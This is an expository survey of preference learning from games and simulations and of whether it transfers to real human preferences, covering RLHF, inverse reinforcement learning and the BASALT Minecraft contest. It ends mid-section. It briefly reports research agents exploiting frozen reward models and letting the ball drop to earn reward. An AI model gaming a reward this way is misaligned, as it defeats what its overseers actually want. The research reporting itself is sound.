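# Whether preferences learned from games and simulations transfer to real-world human preferences

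## How preferences are learned from games, and what could transfer

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that tries to infer what people want from what they do and choose. Engineers use it when nobody can write the goal down as a formula. A chess game can be scored as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but nobody has an equally good formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017). So a person demonstrates the task or judges attempts at it, and a program estimates from that what a good result looks like. Companies train chatbots in much the same way, by having people compare pairs of answers.

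Researchers developed many of these methods on video games, board games and simulated robots. Most of these are fixed-goal tasks, in which the designer sets the goal or the scoring rule and tells it to the participant. The participant pursues this stipulated goal, or judges by it, for the length of the task, whatever they want elsewhere. Outside the laboratory, people mostly choose their own goals, and they change or abandon them as circumstances change. It is an open question whether data from fixed-goal tasks is any guide to people's preferences in ordinary life. The question is hard to answer because several different things could carry over from a game, and some could do so without the others.

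### Preferences, rewards and policies

A preference is one person's ranking of options, such as Ana's preference for a window seat over an aisle seat. A goal is a result that someone acts to bring about, such as catching the 8:15 train. Context is anything about the situation, the person's other commitments or the setting that can change the ranking. For example, Ana may want the aisle on a day when her knee hurts.

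A reward function represents a person's preferences by giving a number to each state of the world, or to each action, with higher numbers for what the person wants more. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that most work in the field assumes human choices come close to maximising such a function, and they criticise that assumption at length. Nobody can observe this function directly, so a program estimates it from choices or judgments, and the estimate is called a reward model. A reward model fitted to comparisons is a proxy, and the 2026 book *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against treating it as an absolute measurement.

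Much of the hope for transfer rests on the idea that a reward function carries over to new situations better than a policy does. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each situation, or the odds of each action. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe the reward function as the "what" and the policy as the "how". Directions from the station to the library are a policy, and they are useless to someone who starts from the park, though that person can still use the goal of reaching the library to work out a route. This is roughly why Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

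### Learning from behaviour

Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy that earns high reward under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour would maximise, or nearly maximise.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods for inferring preferences from people's choices. In one common method, applied to driving, a program starts with guessed weights on features such as distance, traffic and hills, and computes how a driver with those weights would behave. If real drivers cross fewer hills than the simulated ones, the program lowers the weight on hills. It repeats this adjustment until the simulated drivers match the real ones. Google Maps used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million trips, and the quality of its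 recommended routes improved by 16 to 24 per cent.

The trouble is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell already treated this as a key issue in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and Rawat and Rust give the algebra. Let *r* be the true reward function, let γ be a discount factor (how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now), and let *h* be any function that assigns a number to each state. Now define

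$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')] - h(s)$$

where *s* is the current state, *a* the action and *s′* the state that follows. The new reward function adds a bonus for the state an action leads to and subtracts one for the state it leaves. Along any path these bonuses cancel, apart from the one attached to the starting point, so the best behaviour under *r′* is exactly the best behaviour under *r*. No amount of watching will tell them apart. But the bonuses depend on where each action used to lead. Close a bridge, so that the same turn now leads somewhere else, and the terms stop cancelling. The two functions then recommend different routes.

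In an extreme case, the "reward function" scores each action by the logarithm of how often the person takes it in that situation. This function fits the data perfectly but contains only a record of the person's habits.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites results showing that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. This requires the reward function to be the same in each environment. The designer of a fixed-goal task keeps it the same, but a person's reward function may change from one everyday situation to the next.

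### Learning from comparisons

In the second approach, a person sees two short clips of a program playing a game, or two answers to the same question, and says which is better. This is often easier than producing a good example oneself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real example in which someone asked two chatbots who the president of South Africa was. One answered Jacob Zuma. The other answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that it is worth checking because such posts change hands. The person preferred the second answer.

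To get from choices like this to a reward model, a program needs a choice rule, meaning an assumed link between a person's reward function and the choices they make. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. According to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and his term for the quantity it estimates was "playing strengths". So the formula now used on human preferences started out as a way to rank players. It gives the probability that a person prefers option A to option B as

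$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose the options are two clips from a racing game, and the current reward model gives one point for each car overtaken. The driver overtakes two cars in clip A and one in clip B, so r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip A is then *e*² / (*e*² + *e*¹), or about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), which is about 73%. If the person picks clip B, the program adjusts its estimates slightly so that whatever clip B contains counts for more. It repeats this process over hundreds or thousands of comparisons.

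The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, so a raw reward score means nothing by itself. The formula cannot represent circular preferences, because no set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

Christiano and colleagues adjusted the rule by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% in the example to about 71% and caps predictions at 95%. A common generalisation multiplies the gap by a consistency parameter β. When β is zero, the person picks at random, and when it is large, they almost always pick the higher-scoring option. One rival rule, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), assumes that people judge a clip by its regret, which is roughly how far it falls short of the best possible play.

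### Learning by acting alongside someone

In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell imagined a robot that watches a person's morning routine, infers the reward function behind it and naively maximises that function. The robot would wash its own face and try to drink coffee. A useful robot would instead have the coffee ready before the person finishes washing.

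*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a setup that avoids this, called an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share one reward function that only the person knows at the start. Both act in the same environment and see each other's actions, and the assistant updates its estimate of the reward function from what the person does. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that this has an advantage over training on ratings, because a rater can be fooled into approving an unhelpful action, whereas the assistant in this model is scored only by the person's true reward function.

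The person's behaviour changes too, as in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. A person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The person makes two items, in any mix, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two paperclips, with no other information, learns only that θ is probably above one half. It makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to this person, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. So the person should make one of each. That pair is worth 0.04 less, but the robot then infers that the person is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each.

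A person's action in an assistance game is therefore partly a message to the robot, and a robot that ignores this can make serious mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a block-building example in which the person wants one of two shapes. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape and interprets each move as though the person were working alone, nothing the person does will stop it from building that shape.

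Laidlaw and colleagues applied the idea to Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. Their assistant helps a person build a house whose design only the person can see, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each goal is still stipulated, drawn from a dataset of houses.

### Why researchers use games

Researchers use games partly because human judgments about them are cheap to collect. When Christiano and colleagues taught programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots, paid contractors answered a typical comparison in three to five seconds. Games are also exactly repeatable. *Prêt-à-Jouer*, a 2026 article on commercial video games as laboratories for human perception, points out that a given level shows every player the same layout and clutter, which is rare in field research.

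Failure also matters less in a laboratory. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that it is fine for an experiment there to go wrong and break some hardware, while real-world systems often have to get the details right the first time.

The most important reason here is that games have a known score. Leike and colleagues open their paper by noting that games make progress easy to measure, whereas real tasks such as answering emails do not come with a reward function. A researcher can hide a game's score from the program, train the program on human judgments alone, and then use the score to see how well it did. This is a very good check on whether the program recovered the stipulated goal, but it cannot show whether anyone wanted that goal.

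Psychologists who use games distinguish the goal a player pursues from what the player enjoys. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 121 board games, nearly all new to the participants. Their model of a player assumes that people understand and pursue the goal in the rules. They asked a separate group of 246 people which games they expected to enjoy.

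### Four things that could transfer

Something learned in a task transfers if it also works outside that task. The word "transfer" covers at least four claims, some much stronger than others.

The least demanding claim is about the learning method, which is to collect behaviour or comparisons, fit a reward model, and train a policy on it. The method transfers if it also works when run afresh on data from ordinary life, even if none of the numbers learned in the game carry over. The Google Maps result shows that inverse reinforcement learning can work on real journeys, and Liu and colleagues describe learning from comparisons as central to training language models, so this claim is reasonably well supported.

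The choice rule, which is how people turn preferences into choices, may also transfer. People may be equally consistent and make the same kinds of mistakes in every setting. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates the choice rule separately from the preferences. The rule includes how heavily a player discounts the future, how often it looks only one step ahead, and how prone it is to repeat its last move. The players were language models, so the results are not evidence about people, but separating the choice rule from preferences is just as useful for people.

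A game might also reveal a person's dispositions, meaning lasting tendencies such as patience, caution or willingness to share. The most ambitious claim is that the content of the reward model, the numbers it uses to rank outcomes, could transfer.

Some of these can transfer when others do not. For example, Ana plays a delivery game that awards points for speed, and she keeps choosing the fast road over the quiet one. A program learns a reward of 3 for the fast road and 1 for the quiet road, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that she takes the fast road 88% of the time. In real life she often drives home with a baby asleep in the back, and on those trips she takes the quiet road 88% of the time. The content does not transfer, since it predicts the reverse of what she does. The choice rule does, because the same formula fits her real trips once the two rewards are swapped. The method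 also transfers, because a program that collected choices from her real trips would find the new rewards. Her dispositions may or may not transfer, since she might be equally careful at junctions in both settings, or careful only when a crash would hurt someone.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose Ana is alone in the car and prefers the fast road by the same two points, but she is tired, and her consistency β has dropped from 1 to a quarter. Now she takes the fast road only 62% of the time. A program that still assumes a β of 1 will estimate the gap at half a point, as if she hardly cared which road she took. The content of her preference transferred, but the estimate is too low because the program uses the wrong choice rule.

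Much of the disagreement about games is over which of these claims to accept. Leike and colleagues use games to compare methods before moving to real tasks, so they need to assume little more than that the method transfers. Economists who use small laboratory games to measure generosity or patience assume that dispositions transfer. *PrefO2O* (2026), a method for reusing preference data, relies on a claim about content, that human preferences "often contain shared structures that are transferable across related tasks". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think reward learning is suitable only for narrow tasks and for contexts in which people are willing to weigh their values on a single scale. There is also a philosophical objection to the transfer of content in particular. A player adopts a game's goal for the sake of playing, so even a perfect model of that goal may not describe anything the player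 wants once the game is over.

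## The case that games are a sound place to study preference learning

Researchers who train programs on games can accept that objection and carry on, because their research usually depends only on the method transferring. They can use Pong to test whether a program can work out a hidden goal from a few hours of human judgments, then discard everything the program learned about Pong.

When a program trained on people's ratings of essays turns out badly, it is hard to tell whether the raters were careless, the reward model fit their ratings poorly, or the program did not learn to score well on the reward model. In a game, the hidden score lets a researcher separate these explanations by experiment.

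### The 2017 experiments

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues built a training loop that much later work adopted. It runs three processes at the same time. In the first, a program plays the game to maximize the reward from the current reward model. The second picks pairs of one- to two-second clips from this play and shows them to a person, who chooses the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell". The third refits the reward model to these answers, and the program keeps playing with the updated model.

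The reward model gives a number to each moment of play, and a clip's score is the sum of those numbers. The Bradley–Terry rule turns the two scores into a predicted probability for each answer. The fitting process then adjusts the model to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \Big[\mu_1 \log P(\text{clip 1} \succ \text{clip 2}) + \mu_2 \log P(\text{clip 2} \succ \text{clip 1})\Big]$$

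If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they chose clip 2, μ₁ is 0 and μ₂ is 1, and for a tie both are 0.5. Pairs marked "can't tell" are excluded. In the racing example, the reward model gave clip A a 73% chance of being chosen. The pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the person chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B, so an unexpected answer changes the model more than an expected one.

Continuing the questions throughout training matters because, when the researchers collected all the answers at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced a program that avoided losing points but did not score any, so the same volley repeated endlessly.

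The main experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Raters made 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. This took them between half an hour and five hours and covered less than 1% of what the program did. The researchers compared the results with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true score. They also tried a simulated rater that always preferred the clip with the higher score.

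On the robot tasks, programs trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as programs trained on the true score. With 1,400 simulated answers they did slightly better than programs trained on the true score, perhaps because the learned reward also credited behaviour that usually comes just before success. The Atari games were harder. With 3,300 simulated answers, the programs matched or nearly matched true-score training on BeamRider and Pong. On Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a good deal but never caught up. Training on real raters' answers often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer simulated answers. With real raters the program never got past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each human result comes from a single run, so some of the differences between games may be due to luck.

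In a few cases, human judgment worked better than the score. In the racing game Enduro, a program that presses buttons at random hardly ever passes a car, so it can learn almost nothing from the score. Raters tended to reward any progress towards passing, and the program trained on their judgments did better than one trained on the score with a comparable algorithm.

The researchers then tried goals that had no score. After 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper could do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg, and a program playing Enduro learned to stay level with the other cars. The method is meant for goals like these, which nobody had a formula for. But these results are also the least well tested, because the researchers chose the goals, made the comparisons themselves and offered videos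 as the evidence of success.

### The instructions to raters

In the main experiments, contractors made most of the comparisons, following written instructions to pick the clip "in which better things happen". The instructions also defined what counted as better. For Hopper, the first priority was that the centre of the robot should move to the right, and moving left was worse than standing still. If two clips were about equal on that, the one with the higher robot was better. For a four-legged robot called Ant, standing upright came first and speed to the right was the tie-breaker. Atari raters had to play the game for five minutes before they began, and were also given a list of good and bad events.

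The contractors compared clips using an instruction sheet, not by which clip they liked. The sheet has two entries for Enduro. Under one, raters should favour passing as many cars as possible. Under the other, written for an experiment in driving level with traffic, they should mark down both passing and being passed. Given one clip of a driver overtaking three cars and another of a driver keeping pace with traffic, a careful rater would choose the first under one entry and the second under the other, whatever they think of fast driving. Their choice may show only that they judged the clip a good example of racing or of level driving.

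This is an advantage when testing a method, because the experimenter knows what goal the raters are applying and can check whether the program recovered it. If each rater had followed their own taste, a low score might have meant only that their tastes were unusual.

### Finding out what went wrong

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, made more use of the known score. Their program first imitated recordings of an expert game tester and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. They tested it on nine games, mostly with a simulated rater. With about 1,000 comparisons, it beat imitation alone in seven games. In Pong, the trained program won by about 19 points on average, while the tester had lost by eight.

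Ibarz and colleagues distinguish four reasons why a program trained on human answers may play badly. The reward model may fit the answers poorly, the program may fail to maximise the reward model, the raters may make mistakes, or the raters may want something different from the game's score. Using a simulated rater rules out the last two. To study mistakes alone, the researchers had the simulated rater give wrong answers at a chosen rate. Real raters made mistakes in 5 to 10% of comparisons, which did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game with very few rewards.

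In the remaining cases, the raters did want something different from what the game rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human rater marked down clips in which the character died, although the game has no penalty for dying, and the resulting program was passive. In Pong and Breakout, the rater cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The reward model learned this preference, so the program could sometimes earn more reward by letting the ball drop, because the restart offered an easy hit.

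Ibarz and colleagues treat these as failures, which is reasonable if the aim is to recover the Atari score. But a person who dislikes seeing the character die hasn't made a mistake about their own preferences. A known score lets a researcher detect the difference between the rater's goal and the game's. It also establishes in advance that the game's goal is correct, an assurance nobody has outside a game.

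With the game score, the researchers could also see a fault that the reward model alone would have hidden. They took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and used them to train new programs from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new programs found loopholes that kept raising their reward from the frozen model while their real score collapsed. The problem did not persist when raters kept answering questions during training, since they could mark down the exploit once it started to appear in the clips.

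Comparisons also give little information about how much better one outcome is than another. A rater who sees a gain of 10 beside a gain of 11 gives the same answer as one who sees 10 beside 100. A program can work out the size of the gap only if its data happen to include comparisons with outcomes in between. This limitation contributed to a poor result in Seaquest, a submarine game in which collecting divers and bringing them to the surface is worth far more than shooting enemies. The program never learned to surface and averaged about 500 points, against 12,400 for the same kind of learner trained on the true score. The second learner had the advantage of receiving the score at every step, but the limitation would matter just as much in learning the preferences of a person who mildly prefers one flat to another and badly needs to live near a hospital.

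### From Atari to language models

The method moved to text within a few years. In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, including Christiano and Dario Amodei from the 2017 team, trained a program to summarise articles by imitating human summaries and then learning from comparisons between summaries. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) note in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that the quality of a summary depends on which details matter most, which depends too much on context to put in a formula.

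The procedure that became standard for chatbots follows much the same order as the later Atari work. A model first learns to imitate a huge body of text, and engineers then train it further on a smaller set of good examples. The comparisons, the reward model and reinforcement learning follow, as they did in Atari. A prompt replaces the opening position in a game, and two answers replace the two clips. One useful change was to build the reward model from the language model itself, so that it starts with what the language model has already learned about text.

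Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, then brought this method back to games. They trained a program on 9,875 hours of recorded human play from Bleeding Edge, an online team game. The program had to cross a small island to one of three launch pads, as players do at the start of a match. After learning only by imitation, it reached a pad in 56% of attempts. After further training on 300 good examples, it reached one in 89% and still used all three pads, as people do.

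The researchers wanted the agent to use one particular pad and conveyed that preference through comparisons. With about 100 comparisons, the reward model predicted over 90% of new pairs correctly. The comparisons were synthetic, generated by a rule that ranked the chosen pad first, so the experiment tests the procedure but doesn't measure what players like.

The method's spread from games to text is good evidence that it transfers. But researchers can't check it the same way on text, because a summary has no hidden score. To find out whether a summariser has improved, they mostly have to ask more people.

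### Games that give their goals away

Shah and colleagues, who organised a contest called BASALT and wanted this research to succeed, pointed out that a program can work out the goal of an Atari game without any human feedback. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the program learned anything from its raters.

Their main evidence came from Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, who trained programs on curiosity alone. The program predicts what will follow from its next action, and its reward is the size of its error:

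$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here *x*ₜ is the screen at time *t*, *a*ₜ is the action, φ turns a screen into a shorter list of numbers, and *f* predicts that list for the next screen. The program gets the largest reward when its prediction is least accurate. It never receives the game's score during training.

Curiosity-driven programs outscored random play in 70 or 75% of 48 Atari games, depending on the choice of φ. Random play is easy to beat, but in some games they came close to programs trained on the score. In Breakout, each brick the ball knocks out makes the pattern on the screen more complicated and harder to predict, so a curiosity-driven program breaks bricks and collects points as a by-product. Losing its last life brings back the full wall, which it has seen many times, so it also learns to avoid losing it. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers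 are good at leading players through a task. In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curiosity-driven programs could do worse than random play.

Christiano and colleagues saw part of this problem. They blacked out the score display and hid the signal that a game had ended, because a program can learn a lot from its run stopping when it dies. But the game still restarted. Burda and colleagues hid the same signal, and their programs avoided death anyway because of the restart.

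The 2017 programs had no curiosity reward, only the reward model's, so they were not ignoring their raters. But if several quite different rewards all lead to good play in Breakout, a reward model could be wrong about much of the goal and still produce a good score. The experiments without a score are better evidence. Nothing in Enduro favours staying level with other cars, so that behaviour must have come from the feedback. The progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye is also hard to explain by saying the games were easy, since programs trained on comparisons without demonstrations made no progress in either.

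Rohin Shah, the contest's lead organiser, added two more reasons for doubt in a 2021 newsletter. Pong has very few plausible goals, because a player either hits the ball back or loses the point, and a method for discovering goals should be tested in a setting with many. Researchers also tune their algorithms using the true score, which they would not have in a real application, so published results may overstate how well the methods work.

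### Minecraft tasks described in words

The organisers addressed this by using Minecraft, where players pursue many kinds of projects, and providing no score. They described each task briefly in English and supplied recordings of people doing it. Contestants could use almost any technique. Human judges then read the description, watched videos of two programs and said which had done better. TrueSkill, a rating system designed for ranking players, converted these judgments into scores.

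The table lists the four tasks in the 2022 contest, with scores for the best program and two expert human players. The figures come from *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023).

| Task | What the description asked for | Time limit | Best program | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | Get inside a cave without digging down to it | 3 minutes | 0.56 | 1.94 and 2.52 |
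| Make a waterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes | 1.21 | 1.94 and 2.42 |
| Build an animal pen | Pen at least two animals of one kind beside a village house, without harming the village | 5 minutes | 0.28 | 2.52 and 2.46 |
| Build a house | Add a house in the village's style, without harming the village, and give a short tour | 12 minutes | 1.11 | 2.28 and 2.34 |

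The scores are relative to the other entries, so they have no meaning outside that year's contest. A program that acted at random averaged −1.35.

The organisers of the first contest, in 2021, had hoped it would showcase human feedback, but Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that none of the top teams used live human feedback during training. The winners combined hand-written rules with an image classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled pictures. The runners-up relied on imitating the recordings.

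The team in third place started from the Atari method of Ibarz and colleagues, but it ran short of time and replaced human comparisons with automatic ones. It ranked human play above the program's play, the program's play above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The resulting reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, yet training on it brought no visible improvement, and the team left it out of the final entry. A model can learn to tell a person's play from a program's without learning to recognize a cave. A reward model that predicts comparisons well may therefore not be useful, even in the game the comparisons came from.

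In 2022 the organisers gave everyone a model already trained on Minecraft videos, so most programs could find their way around. A team called GoUp won with an average score of 0.73. The runner-up averaged 0.13, and the two human players averaged 2.17 and 2.43. GoUp used scripts wherever its members could write the steps down, and machine learning for tasks such as spotting caves and animals. Two teams that did build their entries around human comparisons, KAIROS and KABasalt, won research prizes but averaged −0.36 and −0.38, slightly below the −0.32 of the imitation program the organisers supplied as a starting point.

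Those last gaps are small enough to be noise. The teams had tight limits on computing and at most ten hours of human feedback for retraining, and they were adapting the method to a large model for which little software existed. The contests are therefore weak evidence against learning from comparisons, though they do show that its success on Atari did not guarantee success in a more open game with the tools of 2022.

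The judges' more detailed answers gave information that a single score could not. In *BEDD*, a later study of the contest data, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) found that GoUp's program created waterfalls almost as reliably as people did but chose poor locations and took poor pictures, which a count of waterfalls would have missed.

### Whose goal the judges applied

BASALT removed the score but still set the goal, so a judge who finds waterfalls dull still has to pick the better waterfall. The goal is also set in advance for the Minecraft houses in Laidlaw and colleagues' later work on assistants.

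Shah and colleagues acknowledge that judges might overlook things that matter or give weight to things that don't. They write that it would be important in a real application to check that the judgments track real-world value, but that for the contest it was enough for entrants to know how the judges would decide. That is a fair rule for comparing methods, but it means that even a perfect entry would have shown only that a program can learn a vaguely worded goal from people, not that those people have the goal in their own lives.

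The task descriptions stipulate much of how players should behave. Players in the animal-pen task must not harm the village, and a clarification lists examples of harm: taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. Each example rules out something a player might do to build a pen as quickly as possible, and someone wrote it down in advance.

Shah and colleagues give an example from ordinary life in which Alice asks an AI assistant to buy her a diamond necklace, without realising that she would then be unable to pay her rent. A human assistant would probably point this out before buying anything. They offer this as a reason to learn from human feedback, since no one can list all such situations in advance. None of their four tasks contains such a situation. A judge comparing two animal pens doesn't have to consider an unstated concern like Alice's rent,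 because the task description already specifies which concerns count.

Data from a game could come closer to real-world preferences if the players set their own goals. The organisers hoped eventually to put programs on public Minecraft servers, where the programs would help players with their own projects and follow each server's customs. Players there choose what to build, and they can drop it when a friend needs help or they lose interest.

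## The case that a game's goal is not the player's own preference

Two separate arguments support the view that the goal someone pursues in a game differs from what they want outside it. The first is that players adopt a goal so that they can play. The second is that raters may only be reporting how well something meets a standard. If either argument is right, a reward model can fit the data from a fixed-goal task perfectly and still reveal little about the person who supplied it.

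### Striving play and disposable ends

In 1978 the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In his more technical version, a game has a goal that one can describe without mentioning the rules, such as a ball passing through a hoop, and the rules ban the easiest ways of achieving it. A basketball player who simply wanted the ball to go through the hoop could use a ladder when the court was empty. Players accept both the goal and the restrictions because together they make the activity possible.

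The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Games and the art of agency* (2019), uses this definition to separate two reasons for playing. In achievement play, a person wants to win, either for its own sake or for something that winning brings, such as money. In striving play, a person takes on the aim of winning for the sake of the struggle. The struggle may serve some other purpose, so someone who runs marathons for their health is still a striving player. People can also do both at once, such as by playing poker for both money and fun.

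Nguyen uses the term "disposable ends" for goals that people take up for the length of a game and can then drop without harming their lasting values. In one of his examples, friends open a new board game in which whoever collects the most green tokens wins. Nobody cares about the tokens until they read the rules. The players may try hard to collect them during the game, but afterwards they put them all away in a plastic bag. An achievement player, whose desire to win lasts from one game to the next, loses interest only in the tokens, while a striving player also loses interest in winning.

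To show that striving play happens, Nguyen describes taking up racquetball with his wife for their health and enjoyment. During a match he tries wholeheartedly to win. If a professional offered free lessons to him alone, an achievement player in his position should accept, but Nguyen thinks he could reasonably refuse, because the lessons would make the matches one-sided and less fun.

The same is true of some party games. In Bag On Your Head, people stumble around with paper bags over their heads, trying to pull off everyone else's. The winner is the last person still wearing a bag, and the best part is watching how long they take to notice they have won. The game is fun only if people try to win, even though the fun comes from failing.

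### What the matches leave out

In his racquetball matches, Nguyen chases every ball and picks the shot most likely to win the rally. A program trained only on those matches might therefore learn a reward of 5 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the free lessons would raise his chance of winning from 50% to 90%, they would raise his expected reward from 2.5 to 4.5. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the program would use that gap of 2 to predict an 88% probability that he accepts the lessons, but he refuses them.

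Watching more matches would make the prediction worse. Suppose the program's possible explanations also include the correct one, that Nguyen wants close games. Someone who pursued that aim directly would ease off when ahead, and Nguyen never does. Every hard-fought match therefore lowers the probability the program assigns to the correct explanation and raises the probability it assigns to the wrong one. Ng and Russell worried that many reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well, but in this case the true one fits worse than a false one.

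Striving players have to put their real purpose out of mind while they play. Otherwise, as Nguyen points out, they would have to worry about winning too quickly. A friend told him about a ten-year-old who enjoyed beating his father at Monopoly so much that, whenever his father was about to lose, the boy gave him cash to keep the game going. The boy had misunderstood how people play games, but a program could have learned from his gifts that he wanted to keep playing. A more experienced player with the same wish would have won the game, so his moves would not have revealed it.

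Players' decisions to stop a game are much better evidence of their own preferences, and of their larger purpose in playing, than the moves they make during it. If a game of Charades makes the guests at a party anxious and quarrelsome, they can give it up, and winning stops mattering to them. A player might also stop because a friend in distress has texted. The Atari and Minecraft datasets contain almost no decisions like these because they record only the play itself.

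### Judgments of goodness of a kind

The players Nguyen describes want to win, at least while they are playing, but a rater who compares clips of someone else's play may not want anything from the game.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that raters typically judge goodness of a kind, meaning how good something is as an instance of its type. A chess teacher can call a move by a pupil's opponent excellent while hoping that the pupil wins. Raters answer questions such as how well a robot achieves its goal or how well a reply follows the user's instructions, and the contractors in the 2017 experiments had a sheet telling them what to look for. These questions are not about whether the result would be good overall, or good for the rater.

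If so, a reward model fitted to such judgments can be a reasonable guide to behaviour in the context they came from, but is unlikely to work elsewhere. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward models for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip and solving maths homework. They object to treating such a model as an account of what someone wants across many contexts and over a long period. They think the method is usually misdescribed, because in practice it trains a system to meet a standard.

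They also give an example about the rater's own enjoyment. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that can produce copyrighted short stories. The same users might answer differently if asked whether such a chatbot would be a good thing, considering the law and the writers' interests.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this view. It analyses seven datasets of people's choices between pairs of responses to find which features predicted the choice. In one dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points, after controlling for length. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what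 the users had asked, so the raters were apparently marking down responses for going off topic. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to avoid sustainability even when a user asks about it.

Other features helped in one setting and hurt in another. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit but less likely to win in a dataset built for training a helpful and harmless assistant. Raters in that dataset also preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests, but on LMArena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, a refusal lowered an answer's chances of winning by 31 points. The datasets also involve different people, so the setting may not explain all of these differences. Raters across the datasets generally liked direct answers and clear formatting.

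Whether raters are applying a standard depends partly on the question they are asked. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, give independent evidence about some fact, or act as representatives of the public with authority over how the system should behave. If designers want raters only to extend the designers' judgment, they can overrule any answer they disagree with. Ibarz and colleagues did something similar when they treated a rater's dislike of seeing the character die as a source of failure.

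The claim about goodness of a kind fits the first two roles well. But Coyne argues that when designers ask people which output they prefer, the answer may be a decision rather than evidence about anything. So the claim is convincing for fixed-goal tasks, where someone has told the raters what to look for, but less so for open questions.

Open questions have a different weakness, because people may answer them without having a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research showing that people often answer to be cooperative, or form a view on the spot. Removing the least consistent raters from the paper's data flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

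Ghafouri and colleagues say that genuine preferences tend to stay the same over time, hold up when the question is reworded, and predict what people do. They expect raters to do well when one answer is clearly better than the other. However, a judgment that something is good of its kind can easily pass the first two tests. The chess teacher will call the same move excellent every week, however someone phrases the question. Only the teacher's choices elsewhere could show whether they wanted anyone to play it. Ratings from a fixed-goal task can therefore be very reliable, but only as judgments of how well something meets the standard.

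### Preferences written by the designers

In some research, the "human preference" does not come from a person. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (Wichers, 2020) starts from the plausible idea that a program pursuing almost any goal among people has to learn what upsets them. Engineers might therefore be able to extract people's preferences from its neural network and use them to build a better reward function.

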